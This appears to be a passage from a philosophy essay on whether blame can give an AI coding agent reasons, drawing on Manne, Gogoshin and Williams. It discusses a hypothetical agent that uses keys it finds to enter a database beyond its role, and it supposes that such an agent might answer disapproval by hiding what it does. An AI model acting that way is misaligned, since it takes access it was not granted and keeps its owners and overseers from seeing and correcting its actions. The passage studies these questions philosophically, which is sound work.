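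Manne thinks decent behaviour doesn't always depend on recognising reasons. People often follow the codes contained in ideas such as friendship, for example that friends don't inform on each other, even when they believe they have no reason to. A coding agent might similarly have learned from human writing that assistants don't let themselves in with keys they happen to find, and so could stay out of the database without thinking about its own standing. On the motivational theory of desire, such an agent would want to keep to its role, so it already differs from the finisher.

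The philosopher Dane Gogoshin argues that responsible agency requires only sensitivity to approval and disapproval. The finisher lacks even this sensitivity, unless disapproval makes it lose work. An agent that is sensitive to disapproval can still be a danger to the user, because it may respond by hiding what it does.

Her message can't give the finisher a new reason in the way that Williams's latecomer got one. He got a reason to be punctual because he wanted his colleague's respect, and the finisher wants nobody's respect. It might learn from the message that she will stop giving it jobs, but then it has only learned more about how to finish things.

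Her anger might also change what the agent wants. A network trained on human writing has learned from many exchanges in which a rebuke leads to an apology and better conduct, so her message could bring out a concern for owners that lasts the rest of the session. The agent would then have a desire-based reason to stay out. But if the concern came only from her tone, an equally forceful message from someone who wanted the records might remove it.

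Developers could also use her complaint in training so that later copies want to be approvable. Those copies would have the reason from the start, without anyone having blamed them.
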